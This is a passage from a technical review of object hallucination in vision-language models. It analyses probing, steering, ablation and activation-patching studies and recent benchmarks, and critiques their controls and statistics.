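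LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the missing object in only 49% of the masked images. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for five of the eleven models. The last column measures how well a model's answers separate the two versions, regardless of how readily it says "yes" in general. This is the sensitivity index of signal detection theory, calculated here from the reported rates:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes rate, visible}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{yes rate, masked})$$

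$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, and a $d'$ of zero means that masking makes no difference.

| Model | "Yes", object visible | "Yes", object masked | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 51.0% | 1.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 33.8% | 1.88 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 35.8% | 1.39 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 5.8% | 2.77 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 35.8% | 1.97 |

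Masking the object changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer from "yes" to "no" in at least 44% of the pairs, so the answer depends on the object's pixels. The model's main problem is a strong lean towards "yes". Without that lean, and with the same $d'$ of 1.66, it would answer about 80% of all the questions correctly instead of 72%. A lean can't explain the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2-VL models, because the largest also has a lower $d'$.

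The researchers attribute the errors to "training bias". As support, they report that LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 score on the same test built from COCO images outside its training set. This would make sense if the model partly remembers individual photographs. It could then recognize the rest of a training image and recall the dog in it, rather than infer a dog from a leash. Removing the dog does not distinguish recall from inference, because the rest of the photograph stays the same.

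A "yes" about a masked image can also be a reasonable guess. If a black rectangle covers whatever was at the end of a leash, a person might guess that it hides a dog. The benchmark counts that guess as an error because no dog is visible.

### Probes and 177 missing dogs

To find out whether the hidden states register the missing object, the researchers trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 7,000 ordinary COCO images, half of them with a dog, and always asked "Is there a dog in the image?". Each probe received the average of the states over all image tokens or all text tokens. They took these states from layers 1, 16 and 32 of the language model, and also trained probes on the outputs of the image encoder and the adapter. They then tested the probes on 177 images in which they had masked the dog.

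The probes correctly classified the dog as absent in about 95% or more of these images. Their accuracy on the image tokens fell with depth, from 100% to 94.92%. Their accuracy on the text tokens rose after a single layer and stayed higher than on the image tokens in the deeper layers. The researchers attribute this to attention, which moves visual information into the text that follows the image. The model's own answers were correct for 80.79% of the images.

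This is some of the most direct evidence against the view that truth directions track only what is expected. The ordinary photographs with dogs also contained leashes, parks and owners, so the probes could have learned to detect these surroundings instead of the dog. If they had relied mainly on the surroundings, they should have classified many of the masked images as containing a dog, since the surroundings are still visible there. The question was the same for every image, so any differences in the states at the text tokens had to come from what the images contained.

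The result is weaker than the percentages suggest because the correct answer was "no" for all 177 images. A probe that always output "no" would score 100%, and one that missed a third of all visible dogs could still score 95%. To interpret these scores, we would also need the probes' results on the same photographs before masking. The researchers chose each probe by its performance on ordinary validation images, so a probe that always outputs "no" is very unlikely. However, a probe chosen this way could still be biased towards "no" when part of the image is black.

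The gap between the probes and the model is also smaller than it looks. The model's 49% on POPEv2 covers many kinds of objects, so comparing it with the probes' 95% is misleading. On the masked dogs, the lowest reported probe score corresponds to 168 correct images and the model's own score to 143, a difference of 25.

Much of that difference could come from where the threshold lies. If, for example, LLaVA said "yes" to 98% of visible dogs, its 81% accuracy on masked ones would imply a $d'$ of about 2.9, and a neutral threshold would classify about 93% of both kinds of image correctly. The probes learned from equal numbers of images with and without dogs, which pushes them towards a neutral threshold, but LLaVA's training did not push its "yes" and "no" answers towards one.

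### A dog direction and a black patch

Even a perfect result would not establish a general truth direction, because the probes detect dogs. Such a probe has a separate direction $w_k$ for each class $k$, and its score is $w_k \cdot \bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the averaged state. A truth direction would have to be a single $w$ that gives a low score to "dog" when there is no dog and to "fork" when there is no fork. A model could have a good direction for each of COCO's 80 categories and still have no common one. The image encoder already contained enough information for a perfect score on the masked dogs before the language model had processed anything. This is consistent with class-specific detection, since it shows that the visual features of a dog disappear when the dog is masked.

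The black rectangle could also affect the score directly. Since the probes learned only from ordinary images, they had no chance to learn that a black patch means "absent". But they also had no chance to learn to ignore one. If the rectangle covers a share $f$ of the image tokens, and we ignore its influence on the other tokens, the averaged state changes from $\bar h$ to

$$\bar h + f\,(b - d)$$

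where $d$ is the average state of the tokens that showed the dog and $b$ is the average state of the black ones. The probe's score changes by $f\,w\cdot(b-d)$. This total combines the loss of the dog, which is what the test is supposed to measure, with the effect of adding black, which has nothing to do with dogs. To separate the two, one could put a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the picture and leave the dog visible. If the probe still reported a dog, the black area could not be the main reason for its "no" in the other version.

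### Does the bias lie in the output layer?

The researchers conclude that the hidden states represent objects accurately and that the bias lies mainly in the output layer. Their main evidence is the drop from 94.92% for the probe to 80.79% for the model. But the 94.92% comes from image tokens in the last layer, and the output layer uses only the state at the last position, so the drop doesn't show that the output layer causes the bias. The probes on text tokens give a fairer comparison, but they also average over positions that the output layer doesn't use. A probe on the last token alone would be the right test.

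The second piece of evidence comes from a caption for a picture with a remote, a bed and a person. The researchers averaged the model's logits (the scores $z_t$ before their conversion to probabilities) for various object words. Among the absent objects, "TV" and "laptop" had higher logits than others, which the researchers interpret as a co-occurrence bias of the output layer. This comparison is between different words in one picture, and some words may have higher logits in every picture. The more informative comparison is between pictures. The output layer stores a fixed vector $u_{\text{TV}}$, so the difference that a remote makes to the logit is

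$$\Delta z_{\text{TV}} = u_{\text{TV}} \cdot \Delta h$$

The output layer's vector for "TV" is the same whether or not the image contains a remote, so the difference must come through the hidden state. The output layer could contribute if its vectors for "TV" and "remote" are similar, because a state that favors one word would also favor the other. But earlier layers could just as well have added "TV" to the state.

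The third piece of evidence is a remedy called Obliviate. The researchers collected captions in which the model had invented objects and retrained only the output layer, about 2% of the model's parameters, to make those passages less likely. LLaVA-1.5-7B then rejected the missing object in 84.2% of POPEv2's masked images instead of 49%. The reported figures also imply a cost. After retraining, the model answered "yes" to 48.9% of all questions and to 15.8% of those about masked objects, so its "yes" rate for visible objects must have been

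$$2 \times 48.9\% - 15.8\% = 82.0\%$$

which is down from 95.4%. The $d'$ rose only from 1.66 to 1.92. Overall accuracy went from 72.2% to 83.1%, and about two-thirds of that gain is what one would expect from removing the lean towards "yes" without any better use of the image.

Adjusting the output layer corrects the model's answers with little compute, and it also made the model invent fewer objects in captions. This doesn't show that the bias began in that layer, because a correction there can compensate for a bias that earlier layers produced.

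### The absent lamp

In a small test from July 2026, LLaVA-1.5-7B began to lean towards "yes" well before the output layer. Asked whether there was a lamp, it answered "yes" for all 39 photographs without one and all 39 photographs with one, so its answers did not distinguish between the two sets. At the position of the answer, the preference for "yes" over "no" began to rise around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20. It followed nearly the same course for absent objects as for present ones.

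The visual tokens did distinguish between them. The test measured this with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how strongly a hidden state pushes the model towards each word, now or later in its output. It multiplies the state $h$ at layer $l$ by a matrix $\bar J_l$, the average effect of small changes at that layer on the final state, and then applies the output layer:

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \bar J_l\, h$$

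All 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary can be ranked by this score, from highest to lowest. At the visual tokens, the objects in the picture had a median rank of 16 and the absent lamp had a median rank of 111. An absent object that the question did not mention ranked 430th. The lamp was about seven times further down the list than the visible objects, although ranks do not measure signal strength directly. A plain logit lens, which applies the output layer to the state without the matrix, gave the same order.

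When the model was asked instead which of two things was in the image, such as a lamp or a dog, it chose correctly 77 times out of 78. Much of the failure therefore comes from the question format. A model that says yes every time it is asked whether a lamp is present can still have enough information to reject the lamp when it must choose between two options.

However, this test doesn't separate presence from expectation. The photographs showed scenes such as a dog on grass or a car in a parking lot, where a lamp would be unusual. An absent lamp on a lawn is a congruent item, so a signal for what fits the scene would also rank "lamp" below "dog". The ranks also compare different words, and "lamp" may rank lower than "dog" in general. A bedroom with its lamp erased would be a more informative case, because a lamp would be expected there but absent. The question also came before the image in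 this test, and the difference between ranks 111 and 430 suggests that naming an object raised its rank at the visual tokens even though it wasn't there.

### Absence without an edit

In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) made 600 pairs of unedited photographs that differ in one element, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. For each photograph, LLaVA-1.5 answered two yes/no questions, one about each version. It was right 95.2% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 48.0% of the time when it was "no".

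These rates are almost the same as the 95.4% and 49.0% on POPEv2, so the black rectangles are probably not the main reason for the model's errors there. The model usually recognized what the photographs showed. When the question did not suggest an answer ("What is the dog lying on?"), 88.6% of its responses were correct.

Kim and colleagues then looked for individual neurons in the feed-forward networks that respond differently to words for absent things. They recorded each neuron's activation at the word in question, "meadow" or "bed", and measured how little its values for present and absent words overlap:

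$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k\, q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of activations for present and absent words that fall into bin $k$. A neuron with identical distributions scores 0, and one whose distributions don't overlap scores 1. The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the middle layers. Their activations were more similar for two different absent words than for the same word present in one photograph and absent in another. These neurons are therefore closer to a general signal of absence than a probe for dogs is.

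These neurons also have a modest effect on the answers. When Kim and colleagues set 900 of them to zero, about 0.26% of the total, accuracy on the "no" questions fell from 48.0% to 41.5%. Accuracy was 48.5% when they zeroed 900 random neurons instead.

The design controls well for familiarity, because "bed" is the present word for one photograph and the absent word for the other. But it doesn't control for expectation, because a bed is unlikely in a meadow. The absent word is usually also the unexpected one, so the neurons may partly signal that a word doesn't fit the scene. Kim and colleagues also selected the neurons using only questions that the model answered correctly, where an absent word always led to a "no". The selection could therefore favor neurons that track the upcoming answer. For hallucinations, it matters more whether the same neurons respond when the model wrongly says "yes".

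### How often models report what is missing

Three benchmarks from 2026 suggest how large the problem is in newer models. Most alter the parts of an object instead of removing a whole object from a scene. This usually creates a stronger conflict with expectation, since an airplane without engines is more unusual than a kitchen without a fork.

| Benchmark | Alteration | Correct on originals | Correct on altered images |
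|---|---|---|---|
| CounterCount, 16 models | Unusual number of parts | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| MissingBench-Verified, 10 models | Expected part removed | 93–98% | 44–75% |
| PriVE-Bench, 8 models | Expected part removed | 84.2% | 52.8% |
| PriVE-Bench, 8 models | Unusual number of parts or objects | 83.1% | 17.0% |

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, generated 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. In 77% of the errors on the altered images, the model gave the usual number. The majority vote of 25 people per image was correct for 98.9% of the originals and 97.5% of the altered images, though a single person would do somewhat worse.

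Models gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of the images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Hallucinated objects resemble the removed parts, since in both cases the model reports something that is absent. An extra ear is visible in the image, but when an ear is missing there is only a lack of evidence for it, which a model can easily fill in from learned associations about rabbits.

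Alzahrani and colleagues also tried to find out where the usual number comes from. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the results, so the models must recognize the subject from the image. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Blurring keeps the evidence and weakens the context, the reverse of removing an object, so the gain suggests that the context contributes to the error.

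They conclude that models have the visual evidence internally but underuse it. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it paid 35% more attention to the relevant region than when it answered wrongly. Increasing attention to that region raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. That average uses the best of 12 settings for each model, so it is an upper estimate, and it is still only a small part of the 42-point drop. The experiment therefore supports their conclusion for some errors but doesn't explain most of them.

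For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed parts from 118 photographs and asked models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly for 75.4% of the edited images and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 44.1%. Most of Claude's errors were the more cautious wrong answer, "hard to see", which it gave for 39.8% of the images. Qwen 3.5 Flash answered "clearly visible" for 51.7%.

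Guo and colleagues attribute these errors to strong prior knowledge, but some of the parts may simply be hard to make out. The object detector OWLv2 had an AUROC of only 0.71 on the same task. When they lowered its threshold until it found the part in 80.5% of the originals, it correctly classified the part as missing in only 41.5% of the edited images. In one case it mistook another hole for the missing drain hole. A vision-language model could make the same mistake without any expectation about what the object should have.

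The figures for PriVE-Bench come from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The prompts state the usual fact before asking about the image, which makes the test harder than an ordinary question. When a part was missing, 43.3% of the answers followed the usual fact, and only 3.9% were unclear or fit neither option. Showing the original photograph next to the edited one lowered accuracy on missing parts for seven of the eight models, perhaps because the original showed the missing part.

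These tests show that researchers could collect many incongruent items this way, and that current models often answer them incorrectly. Because the tests measure only models' answers, they do not show what a truth direction would score on the same images.

### When the edit is itself a cue

A probe can detect from a model's hidden states that an image has been altered. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which linear probes learned to distinguish real images from blank ones. Balanced accuracy was at least 0.99 at the best layer of each of the nine models, and at least 0.996 from the first layer on in eight of them. The paper concludes only that the hidden states register the missing image. The probes don't show that the model represents the answer to the question or uses the signal.

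The same caution applies to smaller edits. If researchers train a probe on originals labeled "present" and edited versions labeled "absent", the probe can learn to recognize the editing software. A steering direction made from such pairs has the same weakness. POPEv2's probes don't have this form of the problem because they were trained without edited images.

For any probe, the most direct control is a sham edit, which alters a similar area of the same photograph but leaves the object in place. If the side effect $\kappa$ is the same in both edited versions, it cancels when one compares them with each other:

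$$s_{\text{sham}} - s_{\text{removed}} = 2\alpha + \delta\,\Delta C + \text{noise}$$

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a related control for models' answers. The researchers had an image editor remove an object from each photograph, then had it reproduce the same photographs with everything preserved. Removing the object shifted the answer probabilities more than the reproduction did, so passing a photograph through the editor doesn't by itself explain the full shift. The control doesn't fully match a removal, though, because only removal required the editor to invent a patch of background.

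Inpainting fills the gap with plausible background, which avoids the ambiguity of a black box. But the editing model has also learned what usually appears in a scene, so it may paint in something that resembles the missing object. It can alter other parts of the picture too. In an example from *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026), removing a television also removed the glow of a pink light from the wall.

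Wen and colleagues studied which objects matter most to a scene description, and they checked whether their findings depended on the model used to remove objects from the images. They repeated all 1,306 removals with a different type of inpainting model and retested all 19 vision-language models. The differences between models and people remained. The researchers also measured how much each picture had changed outside the removed object. These changes were only weakly related to the object's size ($r = -0.17$) and affected people's descriptions about as much as those of nearly all the models.

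Using a second editor helps check for quirks of the first, but both may leave the same kind of trace, such as an unusually smooth area. Human inspection doesn't rule this out, because Wen and colleagues asked their annotators whether the object was gone, not whether the picture looked edited, and a model may pick up traces that people overlook. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out artifacts in PriVE-Bench.

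Researchers can also replace an object's visual tokens, as Neo and colleagues did. This leaves no visible patch, but the encoder has already mixed information between neighboring areas. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to list the objects in COCO images, and it named the target object in 58.1% of cases. The rate fell to 19.4% when they replaced the object's tokens with an average vector, and to 10.6% when they also replaced a border two tokens wide.

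Some of the remaining 19.4% probably came from traces of the object in nearby tokens rather than from expectation. Schaumlöffel and colleagues had already tried to exclude images in which the scene alone was enough for a model to report the object. They erased each object by inpainting and kept only the pairs in which all three of their models recognized it in the original and no longer reported it afterwards. That left 2,248 of 6,403 objects. This filter makes sense for studying how models process visible objects, but not for testing expectation, because it removes the images in which a model still reports the erased object.

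Filtering for clean edits probably also favors objects that are easy to remove, which tend to be small and separate from their surroundings. In *Counterfactual Tests*, automatic checks rejected edits that changed more than a fifth of the pixels or altered the wrong area, and only 35.5% and 41.1% of the candidates from the two source datasets passed. Even after filtering, three annotators judged that the intended object was correctly removed in only 93.3% of their ratings. That error rate is too low to explain why models affirm half of the missing objects, but it matters when a probe scores 95%, because some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be objects that the editor failed to remove.

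## Does changing the signal inside the model show what it encodes?

A direction that separates present from absent objects may have no effect on the model's answers. Researchers test this by shifting the hidden states along that direction while the model runs and checking whether its answers change. If they do, the model uses what the direction encodes, but that may be how expected an object is or a general tendency to answer "yes" rather than whether the object is present.

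### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds the same vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer. With a direction $w$ of length one and a strength $\lambda$, the new state is

$$h' = h + \lambda w$$

and the later layers compute the answer from $h'$ instead of $h$. Ablation removes whatever the state has along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Ablating the direction $w$ sets every state's value along $w$ to zero. Researchers can also ablate a part of the network, such as an attention layer, by multiplying its output by zero, or suppress it by multiplying its output by a number between zero and one.

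Activation patching runs the model three times. In the first run, the model answers a question about an intact image, and the software saves its internal states. In the second, the model answers the same question about a corrupted version of the image, for example one with added noise. The third run repeats the second, except that the software replaces one internal state with the corresponding state saved from the first run. If this restores much of the original answer, the saved state carries information the answer depends on.

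Even if $w$ encoded presence perfectly, steering along it would not help the model tell a picture with a dog from one without. Steering shifts the hidden states for both pictures by the same amount, so if later layers respond roughly linearly, the preference for "yes" changes equally for both. If the model relies on $w$ to tell present from absent objects, ablating $w$ should cause more mistakes. If hallucinations fall instead, the more likely explanation is that the direction carried something misleading.

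### Three changes with the same score

Let the model's preference for "yes" be a weighted sum, like the one for a probe's score:

$$m = \alpha P + \beta E + b$$

The model answers "yes" if $m$ is above zero, and $b$ is its general lean toward "yes". Suppose $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1.5$ and $b = 1$. The model then wrongly answers "yes" for objects that are expected but absent. An intervention could correct this by making the model rely more on presence, rely less on expectation, or lean less toward "yes".

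| Item | Unedited | $\alpha$ raised to 3 | $\beta$ lowered to 0.5 | $b$ lowered to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, expected | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Absent, expected | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Present, unexpected | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Absent, unexpected | −2.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

All three changes get the same score on a benchmark that counts only false affirmations of expected objects. But these numbers are averages, and individual objects vary around them. When the lean falls, objects that are present but unexpected end up closest to zero, so the model misses them first. When expectation counts for less, the model is less likely to miss these objects, but it may miss some present, expected ones instead. Only the first change widens the gap between present and absent objects that are equally expected, from 4 to 6.

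Steering therefore supports the view that truth directions track what an image contains only if the model affirms absent objects less often and still affirms the objects that are present, both expected and unexpected. The unexpected ones matter most, because a general shift towards "no" makes the model miss those first.

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, trained a small set of added weights on questions about materials absent from the picture. False affirmations dropped sharply because the model now answered "no" to every question.

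### Two pathways in five models

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used activation patching to look for the parts of a model that cause hallucinations. They put 1,000 POPE questions to each of five open models, with absent objects that often co-occur with those in the image. In the corrupted run, they added enough noise to the visual tokens to bring accuracy down to chance. They then restored one attention layer or feed-forward layer at a time and measured its indirect effect,

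$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one.

Some components had a larger effect when the model answered correctly, and Liu and colleagues call these the visual grounding pathway. Those with a larger effect when the model hallucinated form the hallucination pathway. Together, the two pathways contain 26 to 48 components per model. Grounding components are mostly in the middle and late layers, and hallucination components are mostly in the early layers and near both ends of the network.

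As Liu and colleagues describe this step, every object asked about is absent from the image, so all the correct answers are "no" and all the hallucinations are "yes". The comparison therefore cannot distinguish components that cause errors from components that favor "yes".

They also report a "polarity flip", in which restoring a grounding component usually helped the correct answer when the model had been right and usually hurt it when the model had hallucinated. They conclude that during hallucinations these components have come to follow the model's non-visual output. But any component that carries the model's answer would show the same flip. Suppose the two answers are tied when the image is noisy, and that with the intact image the correct answer leads by 4 when the model is right and trails by 2 when it hallucinates. A component that restores a quarter of that gap then shifts the score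 by +1 toward the correct answer in the first case and by 0.5 away from it in the second, regardless of where the model's answer came from.

### Fewer false affirmations, and fewer real ones

To test the hallucination pathway, Liu and colleagues multiplied the output of its components by 0.25 or 0.5. False affirmations fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. They take this as causal validation of the pathway.

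They don't report how many real objects the models still affirmed, but one can work it out. If half the objects are present, as in POPE, the share of real objects affirmed is

$$\text{recall} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - (1 - \text{false-affirmation rate})$$

The table gives the results before and after suppression, with $d'$ again measuring how well the answers separate present from absent objects.

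| Model | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects affirmed | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 84.8% → 78.4% | 2.4 → 2.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% | 2.6 → 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88.0% → 73.6% | 2.1 → 2.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92.4% → 78.4% | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 91.5% → 84.5% | 2.4 → 2.4 |

In every model, the share of present objects affirmed fell by at least as many percentage points as the share of absent objects affirmed. Llama-3.2 stopped affirming 14.0% of the absent objects and 14.4% of the present ones. The small changes in $d'$ could be due to chance, given only a few hundred questions. These results are consistent with a general shift towards "no". Accuracy barely changed because the gains on absent objects and the losses on present ones cancelled out.

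Some of the results also rest on small counts, such as LLaVA's 40% reduction, which is a drop from 10 false affirmations to 6. The accuracies reported for Llama-3.2 and InternVL3-8B don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of the 400 test questions, but they do out of the full set of 500, so these results probably include the 100 questions that Liu and colleagues used to choose the settings.

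### What the controls rule out

In one of several controls, Liu and colleagues suppressed the same number of random components in three of the models, and false affirmations rose by 0.7 to 7.2 points. Arbitrary damage therefore doesn't explain the effect of suppressing the hallucination pathway. But the control doesn't rule out a shift towards answering "no", since suppressing a few specific components could produce one.

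A second control altered directions instead of suppressing whole components. Removing the difference between the average hallucinating and average correct state did not reduce false affirmations in any of the three models tested. Liu and colleagues also trained a probe on each attention head to separate correct answers from hallucinations, then steered the most accurate heads along their probes' directions. This lowered the rate of false affirmations by 0.5 to 11.0 points, compared with 2.0 to 14.0 points for suppressing components. They write that steering along the probe directions was less effective on every model, but on InternVL3-8B it lowered the rate slightly more than suppression did (11.0 points against 10.0).

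In their test of InternVL3-8B on 100 questions, the unedited model said "yes" to 47 of 50 questions about objects that were present and 10 of 50 about objects that were absent. Strong steering one way raised these counts to 49 and 37, and equally strong steering the other way lowered them to 39 and 3. Although the direction was trained to separate correct answers from hallucinations, it mainly controlled how readily the model said "yes".

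The last control suppressed the grounding pathway. Switching it off completely reduced accuracy to 50% or 51% in all five models. Partial suppression made some models lean towards "no" and others guess. Liu and colleagues argue that the two pathways cannot reflect a shared bias towards "yes", because these failures vary while suppressing the hallucination pathway always reduces hallucinations. The result shows that the grounding pathway carries information the models need, but it leaves open whether the hallucination pathway is mainly a source of "yes" answers.

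The same control shows that the hallucination rate is not very informative by itself. With the grounding pathway switched off, four of the five models answered "no" to every question and so had a hallucination rate of zero.

Results on other kinds of questions are some evidence against a completely uniform shift. On AMBER, suppressing the same components in Qwen3-VL lowered false affirmations of relations between objects by 16.5 points but barely changed false affirmations of attributes. A uniform shift should have lowered both, unless the model was too confident in its wrong answers about attributes for a small shift to change them. The correct answer to all these AMBER questions is "no", so the results don't measure the effect on correct affirmations.

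### Removing directions built from edited images

*Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) presents CIPHER, a method that removes several directions at once. To find these directions, the researchers had GPT-3.5 add plausible but absent objects to the captions of 5,000 COCO photographs. They then added noise to each photograph, stopping halfway through a diffusion process, and had the image generator Stable Diffusion restore it, guided by the altered caption. The restored picture is similar to the original but may contain an added object, such as a bunch of grapes. They made five versions of each photograph, 25,000 in all.

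They then showed a vision-language model the original and the edited images, each with the original caption, and averaged the hidden states over the caption's tokens. For photograph $i$, the difference is

$$\delta_i = \tilde h_i - h_i$$

where $\tilde h_i$ is the average over the edited versions. A singular value decomposition of all 5,000 differences finds the directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$ that account for most of them. While the model writes a caption, CIPHER removes these directions from its states in the upper half of the network:

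$$h' = h - \sum_{j=1}^{r} (h \cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

The number of directions, chosen separately for each model, was between 8 and 64.

The share of captions with an invented object fell from 20.4% to 13.1% for LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 18.5% for MiniGPT-4, and from 22.9% to 13.6% for mPLUG-Owl2. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Dastmalchi and colleagues report recall, on the version of POPE that checks which objects a caption mentions. Their precision and recall also give the share of absent objects mentioned. These are the results for absent objects that often co-occur with those in the image, with ordinary greedy decoding first and CIPHER second:

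| Model | Absent objects mentioned | Present objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.1% → 8.0% | 64.1% → 64.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.7% → 3.1% | 45.5% → 46.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 11.8% → 8.3% | 60.3% → 60.6% |

CIPHER removed 21% to 34% of the mentions of absent objects and kept the mentions of real ones, whereas TruthPrInt's backtracking lost more than a quarter of the real objects. A general reluctance to name objects therefore can't explain CIPHER's result, but CIPHER could still work by weakening the model's tendency to name statistically expected objects. Most present objects in COCO fit their scenes and are easy to see, so the model could still name them with less support from the context. Separate recall figures for expected and unexpected objects would settle this, but the reported figures combine them.

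There are also reasons to doubt that the removed directions encode whether an object is present. If they encoded whether a caption matches its image, removing them should have made the model worse at noticing a mismatch. In the training pairs, the image also often contains an extra object that the text leaves out, whereas a hallucination names an object that the image lacks. GPT-3.5 chose these extra objects for their plausibility, so the directions may partly represent things that usually accompany a scene.

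Some of the directions may represent the editing itself. A linear probe distinguished original from edited images with 86% to 89% accuracy at every layer, which Dastmalchi and colleagues take as a sign of meaningful hallucination directions. Editing the images the same way, but with the true caption guiding the restoration, would show how much of the difference comes from the added objects, but they don't report this control.

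### Does transfer reveal a universal signal?

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, look for a single direction that contains as much of the hallucination signal as possible. Their method, AOD, splits a hidden state $x$ into its part along a direction $v$ and the remainder:

$$x = (x \cdot v)\,v + \left[x - (x \cdot v)\,v\right]$$

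One small network learns to predict from the first part whether the model's answer is correct, and a second learns to predict the same thing from the remainder. Training adjusts $v$ to make the first network more accurate and the second less accurate. The labels cover every kind of wrong answer, so missing a chair that is in the image counts the same as reporting one that isn't.

When the model answers, AOD computes one set of logits after subtracting the direction and another after adding to it, then combines them:

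$$z^{\pm} = z \mp \gamma\,(z \cdot v)\,v, \qquad \text{logits} = (1+\beta)\,\text{logits}(z^+) - \beta\,\text{logits}(z^-)$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the edit and of the contrast. If the layers after the edit were linear, this would be the same as a single edit,

$$z - \gamma\,(1+2\beta)\,(z \cdot v)\,v$$

AOD subtracts the component twice when $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which reverses the component's sign instead of removing it. Both values are within the range that Cheng and colleagues recommend.

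Accuracy on POPE rose from 84.5% to 90.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 89.0% to 94.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 84.1% to 91.4% for InternVL3-8B. Simple removal with $\gamma = 1$, without the second set of logits, raised LLaVA's accuracy to 89.0%. Accuracy counts both missed and hallucinated objects, so these gains are better evidence than a lower hallucination rate. But accuracy can also rise because a model becomes more or less inclined to say "yes". If the unedited Qwen model had missed about 21% of the present objects and affirmed about 1% of the absent ones, such a change could explain its whole gain without any better use of the image. Cheng and colleagues don't report these rates. They answer the objection that AOD merely favors "no" with one example, in which the edited model found a partly hidden chair.

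They learned the direction from a random 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Unless the split kept the six questions about each POPE image together, most test images also appeared in training.

Cheng and colleagues also report that a direction learned on one version of POPE improves answers on the others, and conclude that AOD captures "a universal bias rather than dataset-specific artifacts". They describe this bias as over-reliance on language priors. On that reading, $v$ encodes what is statistically expected in an image, and AOD helps by removing it.

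Like TruthLens's transfer to Objects365, this result could reflect either a universal truth signal or a universal prior. The versions of POPE differ only in their absent objects, so a tendency to affirm whatever fits the scene would transfer between them, as would a bias towards one answer. Transfer is informative only if presence and expectation conflict in the new items. POPE includes absent objects that fit the scene, but its present objects come from ordinary photographs and are rarely out of place.

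The other transfer results don't fit particularly well with a direction that encodes whether an object is present. The direction from POPE raised LLaVA's score on a test of reading text in images from 16.8 to 27.2, although that test has little to do with object presence. The directions from AMBER's questions about objects, attributes and relations generally had only a marginal effect on the other types of question, though Cheng and colleagues describe the transfer across types as robust in their conclusion. A single signal for truth or a single bias should have helped with all three types.

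### Masking the region the model attends to

Hallucinations may have several causes, in which case no single direction would correct them all. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) tries to separate two possible causes by intervening on the image. In the middle and late layers of four models, invented objects received about as much visual attention as real ones. The researchers used the logit lens to decode the most-attended image regions into words. These words usually matched the object named in the caption when it was real, but usually not when it was invented.

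They next masked those regions and had the model describe the picture again. In some cases the invented object disappeared, such as a handbag that LLaVA had reported while attending to folds in clothing. The researchers call this visual uncertainty. In other cases the object stayed in the caption and attention moved elsewhere, which they attribute to a contextual prior. One model reported a microwave in a kitchen while attending to a region that the logit lens decoded as "vent".

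In the microwave example, the model's visual states contain the right evidence, so a truth direction that signals presence could correct the caption. In the handbag example, the model has misread the image, so a truth direction that accurately reflected its visual evidence might support the mistake.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* uses a different remedy for each cause of hallucination. It masks the misleading region when the cause is visual uncertainty, and replaces the model's word scores with those decoded from the region when the cause is contextual priors. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, 49.8% of captions initially contained an invented object. That share fell to 34.2% when the researchers masked regions for every suspected hallucination, to 40.8% when they replaced the word scores for every one, and to 26.8% when they matched the remedy to the cause.

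Matched remedies worked better, which supports the idea of two causes, but the sorting is rough. An object still mentioned after masking could come from a visual cue in another region, and the model writes a new caption each time, so an object may also disappear by chance. Masking a random region of the same size would show how often this happens. The supplement's results also omit recall, so the remedies may have removed real objects too. Replacing the word scores can have odd effects. In one corrected caption, two benches became two "Hinweis signs" ("Hinweis" is German for "notice").

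### Does the image or the prior predict errors about attributes?

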